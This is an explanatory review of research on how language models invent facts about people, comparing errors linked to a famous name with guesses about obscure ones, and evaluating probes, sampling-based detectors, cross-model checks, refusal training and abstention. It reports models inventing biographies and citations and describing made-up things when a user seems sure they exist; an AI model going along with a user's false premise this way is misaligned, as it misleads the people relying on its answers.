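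In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how an academic's university affects the other details a model invents. They had an OpenAI model write CVs for fictional academics, varying the names and using four universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university in each of their states. The university affected the tenure, productivity and impact that the model gave each academic. Some of these differences were larger than in reality, and for tenure the model reversed the real pattern. An invented career can therefore be coherent but reflect a stereotype rather than how real careers go.

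False details are also coherent in longer texts. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes the false entries in a model-written autobiography as coherent, confident first-person narrative rather than random noise.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list 25 items from categories that often had far fewer, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. The models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. If biographies follow the same order, one about a moderately known person could begin with facts and continue with inventions, with nothing in the text to mark the change.

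The researchers also had models from the Pythia family write biographies of people at five levels of fame, with 25 people at each level. They used software to split the text into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. For the least-known people, larger models stated more facts than smaller ones and also invented more. The smaller models were more likely to repeat themselves.

The same thing happened with made-up subjects, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. The share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of them abstained. Making up a varied and coherent life takes some ability, and a weak model tends to repeat the same text instead. Adding randomness to the choice of each token reduced the repetition but led to more inventions and fewer correct facts.

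Ivgi and colleagues tested older models, many of which had no training as assistants. Even among these older models, the chat version of Llama 3 70B behaved differently, often stopping early or changing the subject. The experiments are therefore more useful for explaining how an invention develops than for predicting how often a current chatbot will invent something.

### Birthplaces, universities and titles

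Some kinds of detail have more plausible alternatives than others. This depends partly on how much of the writing about a subject concerns the fact in question. Ni and colleagues estimated this share by dividing the number of articles that mention both the subject and the right answer by the subject's popularity. Among facts with similar article counts, models were more accurate when this ratio was higher. A film's director is one of the main facts about it, whereas a person's birthplace is usually a minor fact that competes with many others.

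When a language model gets a person's birthplace wrong, it nearly always names a real place. For a famous person, the most likely wrong answers are the cities where the person grew up, worked or died. For an obscure person, the model could name any of thousands of towns, but many of its guesses are well-known cities, and the person's name often narrows down the country.

A wrong university can fit a person even better than a wrong town, although there are fewer universities than towns. An academic may have studied at one university, taught at another and received an honorary degree from a third, so all three appear alongside the academic's name in a lot of text. Universities are also associated with particular countries, fields and employers, so even a pure guess can fit the rest of the biography. There is less direct evidence about this kind of error. The biographies that Zucchet and colleagues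 used assign universities at random, which removes the connections that would make one wrong university more likely than another.

Titles of works have the most wrong answers competing with the correct one, because a model can make up new titles. It may name a real work by someone else, as Claude did for Karpathy, or put together a title from the field's usual vocabulary, so it can invent a work even for a very famous author.

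Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such titles in 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references fail to match any known work for ordinary reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers measured how much the failure rate had risen since chatbots came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 references to non-existent works in 2025.

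The author names in these made-up references were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher's publication record, so models often made up the names too. When the names did belong to real researchers, they tended to be prominent ones, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references.

These researchers fit the topic partly because Zhao and colleagues counted a match only when the researcher's own work was close to the subject of the citing paper. The references are also a selected sample, since the citing authors missed them and were probably more likely to catch titles that looked wrong for the person named.

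## Can the model's own signals reveal each kind of error?

When a model guesses "Portland" as an unfamiliar person's birthplace, it usually gives many other cities some probability too, and the person's name has little effect on its internal activity. A program can measure both without looking anything up. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is harder to flag, because the model arrives at it in much the same way as a correct answer.

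Cheang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this difference by testing detectors separately on the associated and unassociated errors of two small models.

### Sorting errors by their link to the name

The researchers turned Wikidata facts about people into 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of X is". They gave these to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in versions without assistant training, and took each model's most likely answer. Llama got 3,506 right, or 29%.

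Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to the point where a model predicts the next one. The researchers reran each prompt with attention to the name blocked, so the model had to predict from little more than the rest of the wording.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities for the next token, Q is the set with the name blocked, and M is the average of the two, then

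JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80%, and blocking Obama's name cuts this to 2%. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.38. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only moves "Portland" from 6% to 4%, the divergence is about 0.001.

An error counted as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral made 1,284 and 7,655, respectively.

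This threshold is strict and somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers fall below their own average, so an error can depend on the name as much as many correct answers do and still count as unassociated. A lower threshold would have moved more errors into the associated group, so the associated share of Llama's errors, 16%, partly reflects the researchers' choice of threshold.

### The same route as a correct answer

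The researchers disrupted each of the three steps of recall in turn, from the name's representation to the choice of answer, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Correct answers and associated errors depended on the same parts of the model to a similar degree, while unassociated errors depended much less on all of them.

Other measurements are consistent with this. In Llama's middle layers, the numbers that represent the name were about 5% smaller overall for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about the same size as for correct answers.

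The researchers also compared the model's internal states at the last word of different prompts. They used a similarity measure on which 1 means that two states point in the same direction. By layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each state contained much information about a particular person. Among unassociated errors it was about 0.5. Those states contained little information about the person and mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared, so they formed a cluster that a program can recognise. Associated errors were scattered among the correct answers.

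Part of this result follows from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by what happens when they block attention to the name, so blocking it layer by layer was bound to affect these errors more. They acknowledge this and treat the other two steps as independent confirmation. However, disrupting the name's representation can change the answer only through the same attention, so that test is not fully independent. The sizes and similarities are better evidence because they measure the model's ordinary activity.

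### How well can a detector separate them?

A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually summarise its performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give wrong answers lower scores than correct ones.

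Cheang and colleagues tested five signals. For three of them, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The training set had 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and the test set had 200 of each.

| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
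| Internal activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Internal activity just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the scores range from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Even 0.69 is too low to be very useful in practice. At a middle setting, the best Llama probe caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for all of Llama's answers, the probe would catch about 850 associated errors and wrongly flag about 1,100 correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

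Much of the difference seems to come from how well known the people are. Page views, in the last row of the table, contain no information about the answer, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Most of these errors concern obscure people, so a detector can score well just by telling obscure people from well-known ones. This doesn't work for associated errors, which mostly concern people about as well known as those in the correct answers. Comparing equally famous people would show how much the probes detect besides fame.

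The labels also help explain why the answer's probability is a poor guide to associated errors. Blocking a name tends to change the prediction most when the model had put a lot of probability on one answer. Sorting errors by this divergence therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated group, which a detector based on confidence will miss.

The probe on activity at the name is less open to this objection, because the model has not yet formed an answer at that point. The probe's score still fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The relation came before the name in these prompts, so the model's activity at the name could already have reflected whether it could name that person's father. If so, the probe mostly failed to detect it.

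Some evidence suggests that models also represent whether an answer is correct. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with the right and the wrong word, so a probe could not succeed by using only the answer's length or style.

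The probes trained on one set of trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. Some of the signal therefore carries over to new questions, but it may not be a signal of truth, because a probe could still combine the added word with the answer's length or the subject's familiarity.

### Training a model to decline

If a model's internal activity differs between two kinds of answer, training should be able to teach it to treat them differently. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training Llama to decline to answer 1,000 prompts where it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right.

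The trained model declined 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That is about the same rate at which it declined prompts it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

Training on associated errors instead worked badly for both kinds. The model declined 33% of the prompts behind associated errors and 23.5% of those behind unassociated ones. The researchers attribute this to the varied internal states behind associated errors, which leave no common pattern for the model to learn.

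Training of the first kind changes which errors remain. The table below applies the resulting refusal rates to Llama's original answers. This calculation uses figures from Cheang and colleagues' study, but they do not report it themselves.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 1,329 |
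| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 43% |
| Correct share of all answers given | 29% | 51% |

The trained model would make far fewer errors, but a much larger share of them would draw on something it had learned about the person. The calculation assumes rates from a test of 200 prompts of each kind hold for all 12,293. The exact shares also depend on the threshold and on the mix of people in the prompts, which differs from the mix users ask about.

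### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Detectors can use this by sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and measuring how much they vary. A common measure is semantic entropy. The detector groups together answers that mean the same thing, works out the share p of the answers in each group, and calculates

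H = −Σ p ln p

Here is a made-up example with ten answers to each question.

| Question | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Angela Merkel born? | Hamburg 10 times (correct) | 0 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Chicago 10 times (wrong) | 0 |
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland 3 times, Chicago and Houston twice each, Denver, Boston and Atlanta once each | 1.70 |

For Brenda Johnston, the sum is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.70. The detector flags her birthplace, but it does not distinguish the wrong answer about Obama from the right one about Merkel.

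Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and scored their consistency. This score separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for associated errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated wrong answers in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They compared four kinds of detector on science and trivia questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

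| Detector | Self-consistent errors (AUROC) | Other errors (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors. If every error in the test has an entropy near zero, no correct answer can have a much lower one, so the detector cannot do much better than chance. The drops in the other rows are more informative because those detectors do not compare samples. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes still did much better than chance.

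Tan and colleagues did not sort their errors by the subject's fame, so their results do not show that errors about famous people are the ones that repeat. An error can also be self-consistent without being associated, since a model may give "Portland" every time for an unknown person if that is its strong default for the sentence.

The two real examples in *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) run against what fame would predict. Asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" each time, although Noto is a footballer. The entropy of those answers is 0. Asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", although the composer was Ennio Morricone. The entropy there is ln 3, about 1.10. Noto is surely the more obscure subject, but his name may suggest Japan, where baseball is popular.

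Darshan and colleagues compared repeated and scattered errors in four models. They defined repeated errors by the agreement between answers, so the finding that agreement fails to detect them is partly circular, as they point out. They therefore kept the same two groups but measured how much the full responses varied in wording or overall meaning. Scattered errors were still easier to detect, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. These measures also compare several answers, so they are not fully independent of how the groups were defined.

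The strictest test used two models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words, and gave the detector information from only one run. In one model, repeated errors were harder to detect by about 0.1 on all three sets of questions. In the other, the difference was clear on only one set. Repeated errors seem inherently harder to detect, but by much less than results from agreement-based detectors suggest.

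Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found something similar in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1. The model answered graduate-level science questions with four options, 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but its accuracy was about the same. Multiple choice inflates agreement because a model may favour an option for its position.

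Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, may also make a model repeat the same errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. In all ten comparisons, the wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match in the larger model rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which give a model much more to reason about than recalling a birthplace does.

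A detector of this kind may measure consistency rather than correctness. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested four common detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. All four were significantly related to the consistency of a model's answers, but none to their correctness. TruthfulQA is an especially hard test because it targets false beliefs that appear often in training text.

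A model's probabilities may contain information that repeated sampling misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Repeated sampling was little better than chance at identifying the wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. The spread of the remaining probability across other tokens was a better signal, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

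### Are models more confident in popular wrong answers?

Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. On their questions about films, songs and basketball players' birthplaces, confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765.

For films and songs, models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if it appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia articles. After allowing for the popularity of the subject and the answer, the rank correlation for ChatGPT was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. In the open models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

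Birthplaces did not show this pattern, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.04, probably because so few articles mention both an obscure player and a city. Models were slightly more confident in wrong birthplaces for better-known players, with a correlation of about 0.16. This weak correlation fits the idea that familiarity with a person raises confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to turn a model's confidence into a better estimate of whether its answer was right. They gave the network the original confidence, the popularity of the subject and the answer, and the number of articles that mention both. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

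A standard method called isotonic regression, which uses only the original confidence and no information about popularity, achieved most of that fall, bringing the average down to 0.305. If only 40% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right, for example, the method replaces 90% with 40%. It does this for right and wrong answers alike, so confidence matches accuracy more closely, but wrong answers are no easier to pick out.

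Popularity helped identify these errors. Adding the number of shared articles raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. Some wrong answers are closely linked to the subject, but right answers usually have even stronger links. With all three popularity measures, the network's accuracy at judging whether answers were right rose from 82% to 91% for films and from 81% to 88% for songs, but only from 69% to 72% for birthplaces.

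Counting Wikipedia articles also uses information from outside the model. When the models estimated popularity themselves instead, the average share of correct judgements across the three kinds of question rose only from 77% to 79%.

### Does it help to ask the model?

A user can also ask a model whether its answer is true. Tan and colleagues found this method, among others, less effective on self-consistent errors. Cheang and colleagues did not test it.

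Models may be better at detecting false statements about subjects they know well. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) asked models to judge generated false statements, and found that they caught a larger share when they knew more of the relevant facts. Errors about famous people could therefore be easier to catch, if the model has stored the right fact. The test did not compare associated and unassociated errors.

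Asking a model separately about the facts behind its answer may expose more errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a Claude model had to choose between two scientists. The researchers also asked it about the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist and the fact that fitted the right one. In 61% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered both of these questions correctly, so it had the information it needed to correct itself but did not use it. Such questions can't help with a person about whom the model has learned nothing.

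### Checking one model with another

A model's own signals cannot reveal an error if they look the same as they do for a correct answer, but another model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had made self-consistent errors, and Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

They used this difference to build a better detector. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and the detector combines the scores of two probes, one on each model's internal activity. For self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 with a small Llama model as the second model and to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B.

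Some of the gain probably comes from the checker's greater knowledge rather than its independence. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, as the checker, the best detector scored 0.87 without using any of the first model's activity.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs no probe. It measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model. If the first model outputs "Chicago" with near certainty but the second assigns a high probability to "Honolulu", the answer gets a high error score.

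Two models may still accept the same false statement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false statements that each one accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A modest fall in the correlation between the two models' errors only slightly reduces the share of false statements that both accept. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, both models would accept 9.8% of them, and with 0.26, both would accept 8.2%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%.

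Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they paired up 15 models ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. A checker's accuracy can therefore matter more than which company made it.

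Capable models also tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests, especially when both were accurate or came from the same developer. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

These results are consistent with the 9.6% figure. Two models can easily make the same error when they choose among answers with only three wrong options, or when they only accept or reject a statement. They are much less likely to produce the same wrong answer from scratch and repeat it every time. But the 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models, and the rate could be higher for associated errors. Many developers train on much of the same public text, so several models may have learned the link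 between Obama and Chicago.

### Larger models and longer answers

Cheang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and answers of a few words. Results from a larger model look more encouraging. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations as Llama 3.3 70B wrote long answers. Some prompts were about famous people. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy.

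The probes learned from imperfect labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 produced by searching the web for each detail. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, this process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

Obeso and colleagues did not separate associated from unassociated errors. A probe could reach 0.90 by catching invented citations and obscure names while missing many wrong details based on real links to a famous person. Their results show that internal signals can be useful in a large model, but not whether the gap between the two kinds of error persists.

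Longer answers may also make inventions harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run.

Later details in an invented biography tend to follow from earlier ones. Brenda Johnston's birthplace varies from sample to sample, but once "Portland" is in the text, the model may name the University of Oregon almost every time. A detector that samples only the next detail will then find little variation. It is more likely to catch the invention if it samples at the first false detail or has the model write the whole biography again.

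## Does fame really separate the two kinds of error?

Fame predicts how often a model is wrong about a person better than it predicts what kind of error the model makes. Models rarely make associated errors about obscure people, because they have learned too little about them. But they make unassociated errors about people at every level of fame. In the most direct measurement, most errors were unassociated even for the best-known group.

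### Error types by popularity

Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their prompts into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on the most-viewed and least-viewed groups. The last row is calculated from the other rows.

| Llama's answers | Least popular people | Most popular people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
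| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors as a share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

Llama made associated errors about 14 times as often in the most popular group as in the least popular. It made unassociated errors only about a third as often in the most popular group, but they were still 71% of its errors there. The contrast between Obama and Brenda Johnston therefore holds better for obscure people than for famous ones. An error about an obscure person is almost certainly unassociated, but an error about a famous person could easily be either kind.

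The 29% may understate how many errors about famous people are profile-consistent, because the threshold for an associated error was strict and an error below it can still fit the person's profile. If Llama gives a film star a birth date two years too early, the date fits the star's profile even if the name contributed little to it.

The mix of errors may change most among people who are far from famous. Across all three groups, 11% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 60% were unassociated errors. If the groups are equal in size, about 19% of answers in the middle group were associated errors and 52% were unassociated. Associated errors would then make up 27% of the errors in that group, nearly the same share as in the most popular one. On that assumption, the type of error depends mostly on whether the model has learned anything much about a person, and further fame mainly makes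 the model's answers correct more often.

These results say little about wholesale invention, because each answer was a single detail and models without assistant training hardly ever abstain.

### When the model knows the fact

An earlier experiment found no link between popularity and the type of error. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when they asked a question about his professional field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

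The researchers sorted about 200 of these errors by hand into wrong entities, uncertain responses and irrelevant ones. Wrong entities made up 28 of the 51 errors about subjects with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views in a year, and also 28 of the 51 about subjects with more than a million. A chi-squared test on all the published counts finds no sign of a relationship between page views and type of error (p is about 0.9).

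This does not contradict the results from Llama 3, because the categories differ. "Chicago" and "Portland" would both count as wrong entities, so the sorting could not have revealed a shift from one kind of error to the other. Jiang and colleagues also studied only facts that the model could recall in some wording. That excludes people like Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has nothing to recall, and such people account for most of the contrast. The result suggests only that once a model has learned a fact, the subject's fame has little effect on the kind of error it makes when it fails to recall that fact. The model did fail slightly more often on less popular subjects, but the correlation was weak.

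### Errors in whole biographies

The best-known evidence on full biographies comes from *FACTSCORE*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. For ChatGPT, this share fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least.

ChatGPT made about 35 claims per biography. At that length, a biography with 80% of its claims supported has about seven unsupported ones and looks mostly accurate, with some wrong details. A biography with 16% supported has about 29 unsupported claims and looks mostly invented.

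The measure counts unsupported claims but doesn't sort them by type, so it can't show whether the seven errors fit the famous person better than the 29 fit the obscure one. It may also exaggerate the effect of fame, because a true claim counts as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it, and obscure people tend to have shorter articles that omit more. On the other hand, everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so the results exclude people with no public record, about whom a model would presumably do even worse.

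The output of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, does show one sign of wholesale invention. About 14% of its claims counted as irrelevant, and most of these depended on an earlier unsupported claim, as when a model invents an award and then describes the ceremony.

Fame still had an effect when a model could search the web. PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, supported more of its claims overall, but its score for the least famous people was only half its score for the most famous.

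Later tests of long answers are less useful for this question. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write at least a paragraph on each of 250 topics from Wikipedia. The share of claims that were supported ranged from 38% for Mistral Nemo to 71% for GPT-4o. But the researchers left out the more obscure half of their topics because they expected models to decline too many of them. The results therefore cover only better-known topics, most of which were not people.

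### How fame affects abstention

If a model declines more questions about obscure people, it will make fewer errors about them, and the relationship between fame and error will weaken and could even disappear. Here is a made-up example in which a model gets 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones, and every guess it makes is wrong.

| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
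| Questions the model can answer correctly | 90 | 10 |
| Errors if it always guesses | 10 | 90 |
| Errors if it declines nine in ten of the questions it cannot answer about obscure people, but none about famous people | 10 | 9 |

In the last row, the model has as little information about obscure people as before, but it makes slightly more errors about famous ones. Something like this could happen if recognising a name makes a model less likely to decline to answer, as it seemed to when Claude guessed a paper for Karpathy but not for Batson.

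Bang and colleagues tested abstention on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. They estimated each page's popularity from how well connected it was to other pages. All the questions had answers, so they counted every abstention as a failure. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions, answered 53% correctly and got 43% wrong. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, declined 57%, answered 32% correctly and got 12% wrong.

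The Llama and Claude models declined to answer most often when the pages were most obscure. When the large Llama model did answer, its error rate was fairly constant across levels of popularity, as one would expect if it mostly declined the questions it could not answer. GPT-4o seldom declined, and its error rate rose for obscure subjects. Claude 3 Sonnet's rose too, although it declined about as often as the large Llama model did. Declining often therefore does not remove the effect of fame unless the model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

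Training can produce this selectivity. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a critic, a model that checks claims against outside sources and explains any errors. They used it to revise biographies written by Llama 3 8B. If Llama seemed to have information about the fact behind a false claim, they had it correct the claim. If it answered "unknown" when asked whether the claim was true, they had it delete the claim. They then trained Llama to prefer the more accurate versions.

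After training, Llama declined more often to write about obscure people but almost never declined to write about famous ones. When it did write, its biographies of obscure people were shorter and those of famous people were longer. The average biography went from 17.8 correct and 17.2 wrong claims to 20.4 correct and 10.8 wrong. The share of correct claims rose at every level of popularity, so the gain did not come only from avoiding obscure people.

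Like the refusal training in Cheang and colleagues' study, this probably raises the share of remaining errors that concern people the model has learned something about.

### Subjects that do not exist

Made-up names are a convenient way to test whether models invent things wholesale, because anything specific a model asserts about them is false. Bang and colleagues created two sets of such names and asked models to describe the things named. One set recombined the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and the other consisted of fictional businesses, events and products.

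Averaged over the two sets, the share of names treated as real ranged from 6.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 to 86.4% for Mistral 7B. The rate also varied with the kind of subject. GPT-4o treated 66% of the recombined names as real, but only 19% of the fictional businesses, events and products. Invented species names may be harder to reject because they resemble thousands of real ones that rarely appear in training data.

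The researchers also placed the fictional businesses and events in cities and countries that vary in how often books mention them. This might have shown whether partial familiarity encourages invention, but their account contradicts itself. They report that models accepted the fewest names in places mentioned moderately often, then explain why models invent more in those places.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a larger test, shows how much the wording of the question matters. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never occurred in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. They asked six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters whether each one existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did. The models treated the invented terms and names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4% of the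 time when asked what they meant.

Newer commercial models behave the same way. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 9% of made-up names of events, works and places as real when asked whether they existed. The rate rose to 14% when the question was about a date, 28% for a location and 31% for a meaning. A model can therefore have enough information to identify a name as probably made up and still describe the thing when the user seems sure it exists. Anthropic's models also accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 76%.

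Abstaining does not always stop a model from inventing facts either. Jung and Gonen found that 17% of 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer contained false information about something related. When they asked Qwen3 8B about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", it wrote that this did not appear to be a well-documented event, but then gave a false story about a Delta plane and a derailed train in Atlanta.

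They also compared abstention on made-up and real subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type, the abstention rate on made-up subjects correlated strongly with the rate on rare real ones (0.78), but only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.31). When models abstained on a common subject, their responses often assumed that it existed and stated only that the particular detail did not apply or was unavailable. This happened less often with rare and made-up subjects. The difference supports treating abstention over an unfamiliar subject and abstention over a missing detail as separate forms. A model needs the second form when it recognises a famous person but lacks a fact about them.

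However, PhantomBench leaves out people. Jung and Gonen removed them from the set of real names they started with. The made-up names in HalluLens are not people either, so neither test measures how often a model would invent a biography for someone like Brenda Johnston. The rate could be lower than for other subjects, since Gemma-4-12B declined far more questions about people than about cities in Brzezinka's tests.

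### What is known about current models

Recent figures on questions about people are scarce. In 2025 OpenAI published results for PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures. Its o3 model hallucinated 33% of the time, twice as often as the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. The smaller o4-mini reached 48%, according to Blockchain News' *PersonQA benchmark reveals increasing hallucination rates in OpenAI models*. o3 made more claims overall than o1, including more correct ones as well as more false ones, so the increase does not mean that it had less knowledge.

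OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no separate figure for questions about people. The flagged conversations are also a poor sample for comparing the two kinds of error, because users flag only the errors they notice.

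General tests of factual knowledge show that current models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

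A model that guesses on 4% of the questions it cannot answer should rarely invent a biography if it is as cautious about people as it is on the test overall, while one that guesses on 59% may do so often. But the test does not separate famous from obscure subjects, so we cannot tell from these percentages whether a model's remaining guesses are mostly about names it recognises.

A model that knows more is not necessarily more cautious. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong guesses. Anthropic found that when answering factual questions without outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

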